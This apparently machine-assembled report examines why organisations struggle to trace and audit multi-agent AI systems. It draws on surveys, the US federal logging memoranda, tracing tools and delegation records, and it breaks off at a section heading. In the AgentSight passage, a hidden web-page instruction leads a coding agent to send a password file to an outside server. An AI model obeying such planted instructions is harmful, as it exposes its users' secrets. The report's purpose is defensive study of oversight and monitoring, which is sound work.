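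Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down* (2026) reports that 42% of the 681 European respondents were confident they could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to leadership or regulators. Only 11% were completely confident. The 42% is close to Monte Carlo's 47%, even though the two surveys had different sponsors, respondents and questions. This similarity makes it less likely that vendors invented the problem to sell software.

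However, ISACA asked about AI systems in general, many of which are not agents. An answer of "I don't know" is also weaker evidence than "we can't" that an organisation is unable to switch a system off, because an auditor may not know that an engineer there can do it in a minute. That gap in knowledge is itself a governance problem, but the organisation could fix it by giving staff a list of whom to call.

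Most of these samples also lean towards large companies. Monte Carlo excluded organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and Dynatrace excluded companies with revenue below $100 million. In Dynatrace's sample, companies with revenue of $10 billion or more were slightly more likely than average to validate agents with comprehensive logs (31% against 27%). Smaller organisations might therefore do worse, or they might do better because they have one simple agent that is easy to follow. Dynatrace gives a margin of error of 3.2 points, but this covers only random sampling error, not the effect of leaders who declined to take part or who understood "comprehensive" differently.

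These surveys hardly separate multi-agent systems from single agents, which is their biggest limitation as evidence about multi-agent systems. Dynatrace comes closest, finding that 44% reviewed communication flows manually and 36% audited conversations or messages. Tracking communication between agents and their connections to tools was the least chosen use of observability on its list, at 40%. Monte Carlo found that 62% of builders considered agent behaviour their largest blind spot, but that category combined tool use, control-flow breakdowns and interactions between agents.

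Many respondents were probably thinking of single agents. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected their agents on purpose. If that is right, Dynatrace's 1% is hard to take at face value, because it would mean that nearly all the companies in that survey had communication between agents to monitor. None of these surveys gives the share of organisations that can follow a whole delegation chain.

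### Staff and skills

In Dynatrace's survey, 44% named a shortage of skilled staff or training as a barrier to putting agents into production. The figure was 51% in the Americas, 46% in Asia-Pacific and 39% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This answer does not distinguish companies that cannot find engineers to build agents from those that cannot find anyone to read the agents' logs. In the same survey, 39% also named "limited staff or tooling to oversee agentic AI systems", which is about oversight but does not separate staff from tools.

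Deloitte asked leaders how prepared their organisations were in five areas. Talent came last, with 20% saying they were highly prepared, compared with 42% for strategy. Neither company reports the size of AI governance teams or the number of vacancies, so "shortage" could mean one unfilled post or no department at all.

People who do the monitoring also report a lack of skills. Cisco's *Splunk Report Shows Observability is a Business Catalyst for AI Adoption* (2025) states that nearly half of respondents said monitoring AI had made their jobs harder. Techstrong.it reports that 40% in the same survey cited a lack of expertise. The respondents were observability specialists, so hiring more people with the same background might not be enough.

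*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) covers governance staff in more detail, drawing on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. As obstacles to delivering AI governance, 49% of respondents named a poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies, 37% too few resources for the work, and 31% a shortage of qualified AI professionals. Only 10% named a lack of support from the board. The answers predate much of the recent growth in agents, but they suggest that organisations found it harder to staff AI governance than to approve of it.

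Fuelle and Sentinella also found that about half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. At the insurer, someone from one of these teams could probably tell whether the £12,000 payment broke a rule. They might need an engineer's help to read the trace, and the engineer might not know which rule applied.

Privacy teams are the closest group to AI governance teams for which ISACA gives a headcount. *State of Privacy 2026*, a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year (ISACA, 2026). According to IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard*, 47% said that technical privacy roles were understaffed and 37% said the same of legal and compliance roles. Fuelle and Sentinella report that 59% of privacy functions had taken on extra responsibility for AI governance, so some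 of these smaller teams may now have more to do. Agencies that had to improve their logs also told US government auditors about staff shortages.

### Haste and unclear ownership

An organisation with enough money, software and staff can still be unable to trace its agents because it launched them before setting up tracing. Monte Carlo's survey offers some support for this explanation. Of all respondents, 64% said their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support, as did 75% of software developers and engineers. Among the builders who said so, 63% had discovered an agent using data or systems they weren't aware of, and 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

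Budgets also suggest that organisations are adopting agents hastily. Dynatrace found that 74% of leaders expected to spend more on agents in the coming year, while 32% named limited budget or access to infrastructure as a barrier. Companies that can afford more agents can presumably afford some instrumentation, although it is not cheap. Dubie (2026), in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*, reports that 57% of organisations in Splunk's survey spent more on observability than on the infrastructure it covered.

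Deciding who is responsible for agents may be the simpler problem. Pogorelec reports that 38% of Splunk's respondents said their organisation had not decided whether the data scientists who built the model, the engineers who run the infrastructure or the security team were responsible for a misbehaving agent. Each group may assume that another is watching. If so, the organisation would need to appoint someone rather than buy another tool.

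By contrast, Cisco's *Agentic AI Takes Center Stage in CISOs' Path to Digital Resilience* (2026) reports that nearly all of 650 chief information security officers said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. This need not contradict the 38%. A security chief can be accountable for AI risk in general while nobody has the job of responding to alerts from the payment agent. Security chiefs may also think responsibility is settled but not have told the engineers.

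Sekuj reports better results where responsibility for agents was shared. Where only the engineering team was accountable for agents' failures, 70% of builders expected to rebuild much of what they had deployed, and 63% had found agents with unauthorised access. Where engineering and leadership explicitly shared accountability, the figures were 22% and 39%. But cautious companies may be more likely both to share accountability and to launch slowly. If so, sharing accountability would not produce the same improvement elsewhere. The groups must also be small, since the whole sample was 260.

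Sekuj gives the same two figures, 70% and 63%, for builders whose organisations had deployed agents too quickly. The two groups may largely overlap, the match may be a coincidence, or one pair may be mislabelled. If the groups do overlap, the survey cannot separate the effect of deploying too quickly from the effect of leaving engineers solely responsible.

Haste is also hard to separate from a shortage of capacity. Engineers who say their organisation deployed agents faster than they could support them may mean that it should have waited a month, or that it needed twice as many engineers. A survey could distinguish the two by asking teams that cannot trace their agents what they lacked at launch and whether they have it now. If haste was the main cause, older systems should be easier to trace than new ones, because their teams have had time to catch up. If older systems are just as hard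 to trace, it becomes more likely that the shortage is lasting, or that nobody was ever assigned to make them traceable.

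## What happened when US agencies were ordered to keep better logs

In surveys, organisations judge their own logs. The best case in which an outside body checked them comes from the US government. In 2021 it gave its civilian agencies two years to improve their logs. Most missed the deadline, and in 2026 the government withdrew the order. The case concerns ordinary IT systems, such as servers, networks and email, not AI agents. It is still useful evidence about organisations' capacity to keep good logs, because most agencies fell short despite having a written standard, a deadline and auditors.

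### The 2021 order

Federal News Network traces the logging requirement to the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders broke into a company whose software many agencies used to manage their networks. President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021. Three months later the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-21-31, which set out what agencies had to log, how long they had to keep the logs and the deadlines for complying.

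The memorandum defined four tiers, numbered 0 to 3. To reach tier 1, an agency and all of its components had to record a minimum set of data, use a common time standard, forward events to a central point and protect the logs. They also had to give access to the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA helps defend civilian government networks. Higher tiers also required logs that OMB considered less critical. Splunk describes the retention requirement as a strict 30-month rule.

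Some requirements looked doubtful early on. For example, agencies had to capture raw network traffic and keep it for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) pointed out that an agency was unlikely to notice a breach within that time, so the recordings might not justify their cost. CISA had already advised agencies to start with their most valuable systems and log where it would help investigators most.

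### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports which tier each of 23 large civilian agencies had reached by August 2023, when all should have been at tier 3.

| Tier | What the agency had achieved | Deadline | Agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | None or only part of the most critical logging requirements | None | 17 |
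| 1, basic | All of the most critical requirements | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Those of intermediate criticality as well | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All requirements | August 2023 | 3 |

The three agencies at the top were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. The 17 at the bottom included the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which is CISA's parent department. GAO relied on information from OMB, which had asked agencies to rate themselves. Agencies are more likely to overstate their own progress than to understate it, so the small number at the top is believable.

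The 17 agencies rated "not effective" may have differed widely in their progress, because an agency stayed at tier 0 until every one of its systems met the tier 1 requirements. One official told GAO that their agency had completed 98% of the work for tier 1 and was still at tier 0. GAO does not report how much of the work each of the 17 had completed, so its count shows how many agencies failed to meet the standard but not how many lacked usable logs.

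The same agencies did much better at another security task, so general weakness in security does not fully explain their trouble with logging. OMB had also asked them to cover at least 80% of their laptops, servers and phones with software that detects and responds to attacks. By August 2023, 16 of the 23 had reported reaching that target. Part of the difference must come from the targets, because 80% is easier to reach than 100%. Money may also have helped, as CISA had put $257 million towards this software and a related monitoring programme, while agencies had trouble finding funds for logging.

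Progress after the audit is hard to see. GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements. In May 2026, nearly three years after the deadline, it still listed all 19 recommendations as open. Some agencies may have come close to finishing, but none had given GAO enough evidence to close its recommendation.

### Why most agencies fell short

Officials gave GAO several reasons, and many agencies gave more than one.

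| Reason for difficulty with logging | Agencies, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Funding or other resources | 17 |
| Need for more storage | 17 |
| Gaps in technology, or old and complex systems | 12 |
| Staff | 8 |

Fewer agencies cited staff than storage, but the categories overlap because agencies needed the missing money partly to pay people. Officials said two years was too short to secure that money. One official expected to need a team three times as large to manage and analyse the extra data. Another estimated that the work would take more than nine years without enough money for contractors. Staffing was a more widespread problem once the logs existed. Across incident response as a whole, 16 of 24 agencies (GAO included the Defense Department in this count) needed more people, such as forensic analysts, and six had unfilled jobs in the centres that watch for attacks.

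One agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and kept them for a year, so it held about 2,600 terabytes. Its official said that full compliance would mean collecting 70 terabytes a day. If the agency kept all of that for 30 months, it would hold about 64,000 terabytes, or 25 times as much.

The three agencies that met the deadline are a useful comparison, because those that missed it had an obvious reason to blame their budgets. Officials at the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that began before the memorandum. Agriculture had already been merging its security operations centres under a 2018 instruction, and the Small Business Administration had started to streamline its security services. The National Science Foundation credited close work with the supplier of its log-analysis software and a better licence.

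Two of the three successful agencies are small, but so are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, which were at tier 0. A head start is a more plausible explanation than size. An agency that had already brought its security work together could spend the two years collecting more logs, while others first had to connect separate systems. This effect has not been measured, and the evidence for it is limited to three successes and officials' explanations of their own results.

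### The log that cost extra

Organisations cannot get some logs because their suppliers decide who receives them. In 2023 hackers linked to China stole email from accounts that Microsoft hosted for the State Department, the Commerce Department and other organisations. State Department staff discovered the theft in June by following up an alert they had set up on a log that recorded access to individual messages.

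At the time, Microsoft offered such logs only to customers with a particular audit licence. An agency with a cheaper licence could have had no record of which messages the intruders opened, even with ample storage and a full team of analysts.

In 2024, after a six-month pilot with several agencies, CISA announced that Microsoft would give the expanded logs to all agencies using its audit service, regardless of licence. Microsoft would switch the logs on automatically and keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. CISA says suppliers should provide good audit logs at no extra charge.

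The State Department was at tier 0 in August 2023, two months after it caught the intruders. Its rating depended on how many of the required logs it kept, but to catch the theft it needed only one log that showed the intrusion and staff who were watching it. The department was also fortunate that the attack left traces in a log it had paid for. Broad coverage matters because investigators can't know in advance which log they will need.

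### The 2026 replacement

On 22 May 2026, OMB's director, Vought (2026), rescinded M-21-31 with immediate effect and replaced it with memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. Vought wrote that the old order had improved basic capabilities, but that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use, had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

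The memorandum contains no cost figures to support this judgement. The audit's findings could also mean that OMB asked for reasonable logs but agencies never got the money to keep them. GAO had examined the same shortfall in 2023 and said it was essential that agencies meet the tiers. If funding was the problem, the remedy would be more money, but OMB chose to ask for less logging.

M-26-14 gives logs two purposes: to spot suspicious activity as it happens, and to reconstruct events after a suspected breach. Instead of a long list of log types, it names eleven activities that an agency's logs must support. The only field it requires outright is an accurate timestamp, but the first five activities imply most of the others. From the logs, an agency must be able to work out:

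- which identity performed an operation
- the source and destination of network traffic
- which items someone read, changed or destroyed
- which actions changed anyone's privileges
- what equipment someone added, removed or modified.

The other six cover monitoring for threats and unusual behaviour, tracing how an attacker got in, measuring how much data an incident affected, and sending alerts.

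Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months, meaning that analysts can use them at once without preparing the data. They must keep logs retrievable for a year, but retrieval can involve steps such as moving files out of an archive. For the agency that expected to collect 70 terabytes a day, a year's logs would come to about 26,000 terabytes. That is 60% less than under the 30-month rule but still ten times what the agency held, so it would also have to collect less. According to Splunk, agencies may now drop sources of little value if they can show that they still meet the two purposes. Microsoft's default retention period of 180 days is too short for the one-year rule, so an agency that relies on those email logs has to extend the period or export the logs.

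A new maturity model rates each system on five elements. Level 0 means that the system does not meet level 1.

| Element | Level 1, Initial | Level 2, Intermediate | Level 3, Advanced | Level 4, Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of equipment and software in the central inventory | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily | 95%, updated daily |
| Share of inventory with the required logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
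| Share of baseline requirements that alerts cover | Under 50% | 50–70% | At least 70% | At least 95% |
| Retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |
| Protection | Stored | Encrypted in storage | Also encrypted in transit and regularly hashed | Also temporary access, regular reviews and two approvals to retire logs |

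A system's lowest-rated element sets its overall level. A system with 95% coverage and a year of searchable logs would still be at level 1 if the agency stored those logs unencrypted. This is as strict as the old all-or-nothing rule, but it applies to one system at a time, and agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level. The agency that had finished 98% of its work would no longer look the same as one that had barely started.

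At the Advanced level, the inventory must list at least 90% of a system's equipment and software, and the required logs must exist for at least 90% of what is listed. A system can therefore pass with logs for only 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of its equipment and software. At level 1, the minimum is 35%. Items missing from the inventory don't count against the logging percentage, so a poor inventory can make coverage look better than it is.

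The memorandum is also inconsistent about retention. Its baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but its Advanced level, the highest with a deadline, requires only three. An agency could therefore meet that deadline and still violate the baseline. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) notes the mismatch and advises agencies to design for six months.

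### CISA's guidance and AI agents

OMB gave CISA 90 days to write a reference architecture, a guide to designing a logging system that meets the new requirements. CISA published it on 20 August 2026, the last day allowed, and the agencies' own deadlines run from that date. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) gives 18 November 2026 as the deadline for their logging plans. They then have until 18 December to reach level 1 on every element, until 16 February 2027 for level 2 and until 6 July 2027 for level 3. It is therefore too early to tell whether they will do better than they did under the old order.

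The architecture starts from what investigators need to find out rather than what the agency's software already collects. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) explains why CISA separates collecting logs from being able to use them. A source can be fully connected and still fail in an incident because its data arrives late, lacks important details, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary. CISA also warns against storing every log permanently in one analysis platform. This becomes expensive as volumes grow, and if the platform trims events as they arrive, the trimmed version may be the only copy. One appendix is a checklist for testing whether a logging plan works in practice.

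The guidance covers AI agents. Barmettler reports that agencies should log users' prompts, system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), the model's outputs, the agent's decisions and actions, and the model's lineage (where it came from and how it has changed). The records should hold enough context to distinguish normal behaviour from an attempt to manipulate the agent or get past its safeguards. Barmettler works for Swish, which sells M-26-14 readiness assessments, so the blog post has a commercial purpose. However, its account of CISA's approach to AI broadly agrees with Zorz's.

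Records like these would give the insurer much of what it needs to explain the £12,000 payment. But Barmettler's list does not mention handoffs, a shared trace ID or the person who authorised the task, so the insurer might still struggle to link the agents' records or establish whose authority the payment agent acted on.

Zorz reports that CISA's guidance also covers AI that helps to analyse logs, and treats the AI's outputs as derived data, not as records of events. Agencies should keep each output linked to the original record so that someone can check or challenge it. People should review actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. If the insurer followed this guidance when using a model to summarise the claim, it would need to keep the underlying traces as well as the summary.

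Reactions to the change were mixed. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) quotes John Harmon of Elastic, which sells log-search software, praising the new memorandum for its focus on real-time threat detection and the flexibility it gives agencies. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, who served in the Biden administration's cyber policy office, criticised the timing and described the change as a move from M-21-31 "to nothing". OMB had withdrawn the old rules at least 90 days before CISA's guidance was due, and agencies then had another 90 days to write their plans. Leiserson argued that this would give agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more.

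That is a slight overstatement, because the memorandum set out the new baseline from the day it was issued. But it set no deadline for meeting it until CISA published, and an agency short of money could easily have postponed the work. GAO will also now judge its 19 open recommendations against M-26-14, so agencies that never met the first standard have a new one, with new deadlines.

### From servers to agents

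To produce the logs, agencies had to find storage, money and staff, and most could not do so in two years. A company that decides its AI agents must be traceable faces similar problems, and many leaders already report staff shortages in surveys. Earlier work on logging is likely to matter for companies too. An insurer that keeps its existing logs in four separate stores has to join them before adding its agents' traces, a step it could skip if it already had one searchable store.

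The agencies' failure rate (20 of 23 missed tier 3) is less likely to carry over to companies trying to trace their agents. Twelve agencies blamed gaps in technology or old and complex systems, and a federal department may have to add logging to decades-old equipment. Most agent systems are new, and a company can add logging to three agents before it launches them. It may also be able to approve the money in weeks, without waiting for a government budget.

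The purpose of the logs also differs. M-21-31 and M-26-14 are mainly about catching intruders, who are detected when they do things they have no permission to do. The insurer's payment agent used its own account to send money to a real customer, as it does every day. A log that met M-26-14's baseline could record the account, the time and the items that changed without showing anything suspicious. The mistake was in the content of a message between agents, which the baseline does not require logs to include. M-26-14 could be a starting point for agents' logs, but it would need additions.

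Agents act through ordinary systems, such as policy databases and email, whose logs can provide an independent check on the agents' own logs. If the insurer's ordinary logs are as patchy as those of many federal agencies, it could trace every message between its agents and still be unable to confirm that the policy database returned the limit the assessment agent recorded.

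## What current logging tools capture and miss

The federal agencies struggled to keep logs of even familiar technologies such as servers, networks and email. An organisation with AI agents may also find that its logging tools don't record what it needs to know. Published research suggests that the available methods record each agent's own actions in detail, but are less consistent in recording what passes between agents, what permissions applied and why an agent acted.

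### Sixteen logging methods compared

Wang and colleagues searched five digital libraries and leading conferences and journals for work published from 2023 to August 2026 and found 117 candidate papers. They kept only papers that dealt directly with records that agents produce while running, made a real contribution to producing, organising or analysing those records, and gave enough detail for comparison. After further screening and some additions by hand, they had 90 studies.

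One paper compared 16 studies of logging on ten yes-or-no measures. Three measures cover whether a logging method records at the level of the run, the call or the communication. Five cover whether it records context, inputs and results, timings and costs, reasoning, and permissions. The last two cover how it collects the data.

Most of the methods record calls to models and tools well, including their inputs and outputs. Handoffs between agents are harder to record, because the message sent must be linked to the message received. The triage agent's log may show that it sent a message, and the assessment agent's log that it received one, without anything to establish that they were the same message.

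Permissions and reasons also appear in fewer of the methods. Code that records a payment call can copy the amount and time from the call. The call may not contain the agent's spending limit or its reason for paying, so a programmer has to add them. Some software tries to reconstruct missing reasons afterwards from an agent's inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues point out that these reasons are inferred, not recorded by the agent.

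The survey covers published research rather than the products that companies buy, and it left out industrial documentation that lacked technical detail. A "yes" means only that a method records some information of that kind, whether or not it does so reliably.

### Collecting data inside and outside the agent

Most of the approaches put logging code inside the agent's own software. AgentTrace, the logging tool by AlSayyad and colleagues, wraps each of the agent's public methods, the named operations that other code can call. When the payment agent's "send payment" method is called, the wrapper records a summary of the inputs, lets the method run, and then records the duration and a summary of the result. AgentTrace saves reasoning separately, but only if the output marks where the reasoning begins and ends.

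AgentTrace also modifies common software libraries for web requests and databases so they produce spans. Because this added code runs inside the agent, it can record which agent acted and at which step.

The logging tool built by AlSayyad and colleagues misses any action that doesn't go through a wrapped method or a modified library. If an agent writes a short script and runs it, the log may contain one entry for running the script and nothing about the files the script opened. The wrapper's summaries might also omit details such as the amount of a £12,000 payment. AlSayyad and colleagues designed the tool so that a logging failure never stops the agent, so a payment can go through without a record. They report no measurements of the tool's coverage or speed.

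AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead collects data from outside the agent, using eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the core of an operating system. Some of its probes copy the agent's messages to the model before they are encrypted and the model's answers after they are decrypted. Others record the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. AgentSight then matches answers to actions using three clues: whether the agent's process started the program, whether the action came within a fraction of a second of the answer, and whether the same filename, address or command appears in both.

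In one test, a web page with a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send a password file to an outside server as a supposed step in building software. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and condensed 521 events into 37, which a second model judged to be an attack. Instrumentation inside the agent might have recorded only a successful command. Across three coding tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. But these were demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the system links an action to the wrong answer.

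Such errors seem likely at a busy insurer. If one process handles forty claims at once, the claims share a process and overlap in time, so only matching text can tell them apart. AgentSight would probably capture the prompt that gave the assessment agent the £12,000 figure, but not the permission the agent was using, unless the prompt contained it. The insurer also cannot install probes on another company's machines.

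Inside and outside collection complement each other, but Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine them. Outside collection has become easier. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of its eBPF tool, which collects metrics and traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code.

### How a handoff breaks a trace

Wherever the data comes from, the trace identifier has to survive the journey between agents. In an ordinary web request, it travels in a header, a labelled line attached to the request. tianpan.co's *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (2026) explains why this fails when one agent leaves work for another in a message queue. At the insurer, it would happen like this:

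1. The claims website calls the triage agent, and the header carries trace ID 71.
2. The triage agent reads the invoice. Its spans all carry ID 71.
3. It puts a message in the queue with the customer's name and the amount. The header belonged to the web request, so it does not go into the message unless a programmer has written code to copy it.
4. The triage agent finishes normally, and no component reports an error.
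5. Ten minutes later, the assessment agent picks up the message. Its instrumentation finds no trace ID, so it creates a new one, 98, and opens a root span.
6. The assessment agent calls the payment agent directly and passes on ID 98, which the payment agent passes to the bank interface.

The insurer now has two traces that both look complete. An investigator who starts from the £12,000 payment can follow trace 98 back to the assessment agent, where it stops. Searching the triage records for the same amount would not find the other trace if the triage agent correctly recorded £1,200 and the figure changed in the message, which is the case the insurer needs to explain. A claim number in both traces would help, though it might match several traces if the system had retried the claim.

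A direct call can also lose the identifier if something between the agents removes it, even when every agent is correctly instrumented. In February 2026 a developer proposed a repair to kagent, an open-source system for running agents, because its central controller was dropping the trace header from requests to agents (syn-zhu, 2026, *fix*).

### What the agent protocols carry

Shared protocols can make such losses less likely by reserving a place for the identifier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, reserves one label in its messages for the trace ID and parent span, one for extra tracing data, and one, called baggage, for other details such as a customer number. According to *Distributed Tracing For MCP*, a conference talk description on Sessionize, the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 standardised the use of these labels. Cole (2025) wrote the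 same convention for the Agent Client Protocol.

A reserved label does not produce a trace unless developers also set up tracing. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the documentation for MCP's Ruby software kit, states that the kit passes the labels through unchanged and leaves developers to connect them to a tracing tool. The Python kit gained built-in tracing in March 2026, but it records spans only after the user configures it, according to Kludex (2026) in *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*. Langfuse, which makes a tracing tool, warns that the client and server in an MCP connection produce separate traces by default.

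Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that call other agents, including ones built by different teams. Its guidance recommends, but does not require, that both sides take part in tracing and pass the identifier in web headers. Openlayer, another tracing vendor, reports that the identifier is passed automatically when developers use A2A's Python or JavaScript kit with OpenTelemetry.

Suppose the insurer's assessment agent asks an outside loss adjuster's agent to estimate the damage to the floor. The trace ID can reach the adjuster, but the adjuster's spans stay in the adjuster's store. Openlayer can show a single trace only if both companies send it their records, and the adjuster may refuse because its prompts contain confidential information. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an alternative in which an agent returns a structured list of its calls to tools and other agents. If the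 adjuster's agent used a third agent, the list could include that agent's steps only if it also supported the extension. The insurer would also be relying on the adjuster's account of its own work.

Identity is a separate problem, because a trace ID does not identify anyone. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, proposes carrying the identifier of the user who delegated authority as baggage. That would help within one company, but an outside adjuster might not know who "user 318" is and would need a way to check that no component had changed the number. A login check between the companies can establish that the insurer sent the request, but not which employee authorised it.

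### Why a trace is not a record of authority

Even inside one company, a complete trace may not show whose authority an agent was using. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a person or service gives to an agent. A trace groups actions by cause, not by who authorised them, so one delegation can produce many unconnected traces, and one trace can contain actions under several delegations.

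Suppose the head of claims has authorised the assessment agent to settle routine claims up to £2,000, and the finance director has authorised it to settle a batch of storm claims up to £15,000 each. The trace shows that the assessment agent asked the payment agent to send £12,000. That payment was within the limit if the agent was acting for the finance director, but six times the limit if it was acting for the head of claims. The trace would be the same in both cases unless a span recorded which authorisation the agent used.

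Mishra and Sharad prove that for any log of two or more actions that omits the delegation, at least two different assignments of actions to delegations would produce the same log. The short example in their main text does not work, because its two supposedly different assignments are identical, but the proof in the appendix does not depend on it. The result is a special case of the missing-field problem, so it does not apply to a log that records the delegation for each action.

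It might seem enough to add a delegation ID to every span, and OpenTelemetry can already carry one. Mishra and Sharad argue that this would not settle four things:

- how to link a delegation to the further delegations that an agent creates when it passes work on
- who may issue an ID, and how to tie it to a verified person
- whether "share" or "write" means the same thing in different tools
- whether a missing ID means that nobody delegated the action or that the record is incomplete.

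The proposed remedy is a gateway between the agents and their tools. It issues an ID for each delegation, ties it to an authenticated person or service, records the parent delegation, translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, and marks any action that arrives without a delegation. In a small test, this added 247 bytes to each record and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

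They also simulated three kinds of work to test how well an investigator could find the actions under a delegation without the gateway. Grouping actions by trace recovered a median of only 6% of them when an agent ran parallel tasks and 4% when it retried failed steps. It recovered all of them when agents delegated to other agents, but only because each delegation in that simulation happened to produce a single connected trace. Grouping by time usually found all the actions but could also include actions from other delegations.

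These figures probably overstate the problem in practice. Mishra and Sharad, who work for Splunk, chose conditions that would expose failures, and only 60–80% of the simulated events carried a trace ID. The gateway's perfect score was guaranteed because it writes the correct answer into the record. It records nothing about actions that bypass it, and it cannot detect whether an agent did what the person intended. If a malicious document caused the payment agent to send money, the gateway would still attribute the payment to whoever had delegated the task.

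### A shared vocabulary still in development

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to model calls, agents and tools, so that one company's software can interpret another's spans. The conventions are still changing, and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release in the new repository.

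OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells makers of older instrumentation to keep the old names by default. This protects existing dashboards, but two agents in one company can then label the same fact differently, and a search for one label would miss records that use the other.

The agent conventions define spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool, but no separate span for a handoff or a human approval. When the assessment agent calls the payment agent directly, an invocation span can represent the handoff. If it leaves a message in a queue instead, no span obviously fits. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI*, an independent proposal, adds fields for handoffs, though these help only where every tool involved recognises them.

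The insurer can add its own "approved by" field without waiting for the standard to be finished. The engineering work may be a greater obstacle than the unfinished standard. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that someone has to find suitable places in each agent framework to collect data, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the output and update the instrumentation as the framework changes. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

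### Security flaws in six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues ran an automated scanner, Agent Audit, on six well-known open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic security gaps are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. This makes some sense because if agents don't authenticate one another, for example, a log may attribute a message to the wrong agent. But they describe the scan as indirect evidence, because it looked for security flaws and not for missing logs. A secure tool could keep no log, while an insecure payment tool that accepts any amount the model writes could still log every amount correctly.

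Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and larger projects can produce more findings simply because they have more code. The scanner examined code without running it, so it could not show what a live system would record. Several of the projects began as research software, and companies may add logging before they use such code. Nian and colleagues helped develop the scanner and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. A more direct test would be to run each project, list its actions from an independent source and count how many appear in its logs.

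### Missing technology and unused tools

Organisations have plenty of products for tracing their agents. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* listed 13 in November 2026, ten of which were open source or had an open-source edition. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) divide the wider market into tools that evaluate models' answers, tools that track the development of models, and general observability suites, and argue that none of these provides everything an auditor needs. They are promoting a competing product, but their description fits the survey in which most builders said that tracing a failure took several tools or a lot of manual work.

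The gaps differ in how much an organisation could fix with what already exists.

| Gap | What exists now | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that split at a queue or controller | Standard identifiers and free tracing tools | Engineers to pass the identifier on and test that it arrives |
| Approvals missing from the log | Custom fields in any logging tool | A decision to record them, and later a standard name |
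| Actions outside the agent's software | eBPF tools | A reliable way to match each action to an agent and a task |
| Unknown delegations | A prototype gateway | Tests in real organisations and a shared standard |
| Steps taken by another company's agent | Trace IDs that can cross between companies | Access to the other company's records and verified identities |
| An agent's reasons | Whatever reasoning text the model produces | A way to tell whether the text reflects why the agent acted |

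The first two gaps exist mostly because organisations don't use tools that are already available. An insurer that controls all three of its agents, for example, could give them a shared trace ID and an approval field. This instrumentation takes skilled work, so a small team may reasonably have put it off. There is no good count of how many organisations have left tracing switched off.

Missing technology explains more of the other four, but it does not fully explain any of them. The prototype gateway suggests that recording delegation could become routine, and between companies, contracts are as much of an obstacle as software.

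## Experiments on whether agent logs can be trusted

A complete log can still be wrong. An auditor has little reason to doubt a clear entry that names the wrong agent, whereas a gap in the log would prompt a search for other evidence. In 2026 researchers tested how a log can end up naming the wrong agent, how much overhead it adds to prevent this, and how much an auditor can recover when the log is missing.

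### The wrong agent in the ledger

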